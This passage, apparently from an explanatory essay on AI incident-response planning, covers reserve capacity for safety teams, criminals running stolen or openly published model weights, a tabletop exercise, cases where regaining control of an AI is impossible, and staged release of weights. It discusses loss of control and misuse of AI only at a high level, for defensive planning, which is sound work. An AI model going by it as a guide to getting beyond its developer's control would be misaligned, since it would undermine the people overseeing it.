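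Roughly three times in four, no incident occurs, and the team with a reserve meets its internal targets and spends the last eight weeks finishing the training records. By week 78 it has done everything in the more ambitious plan, though it promised less.

The example assumes that both companies need eight weeks, but the company without reserves would probably take longer, because it would have to find investigators, agree on who is in charge and build a fallback during the emergency. The example may also overstate the loss for both companies by assuming that the response needs everybody. If six of the ten engineers could handle it and the other four could carry on, the team would lose about five weeks of work instead of eight.

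A second incident would take more time than the plan allows. The head of safety would then drop goals in the agreed order. The training records would probably go first and the secure test environments last, because the next release depends on those environments.

### If the criminals have their own copy

Blocking accounts and moving customers to an older model achieve nothing if the criminals are running a copy of the model on their own computers, either because they stole the weights or because the developer published them. Shamir and colleagues put their players in this position in the second half of the European exercise, when a competitor released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards. The measures that had given ministers some leverage over FlowGPT no longer helped.

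Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases where regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly from those where it is impossible. In the impossible cases, he recommends investing immediately in making other systems harder to attack. Much the same applies to weights that anyone can copy. The developer then has to put its people, money and time into helping the potential victims. Its engineers could use the same model to look for weaknesses in the payment companies' software and help repair them before the criminals find them.

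A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can also offer the model only through its own service for the first several months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. The delay makes outside researchers wait and won't reveal every danger, but if an incident occurs during that period, the developer can still withdraw the model and learn from what happened.
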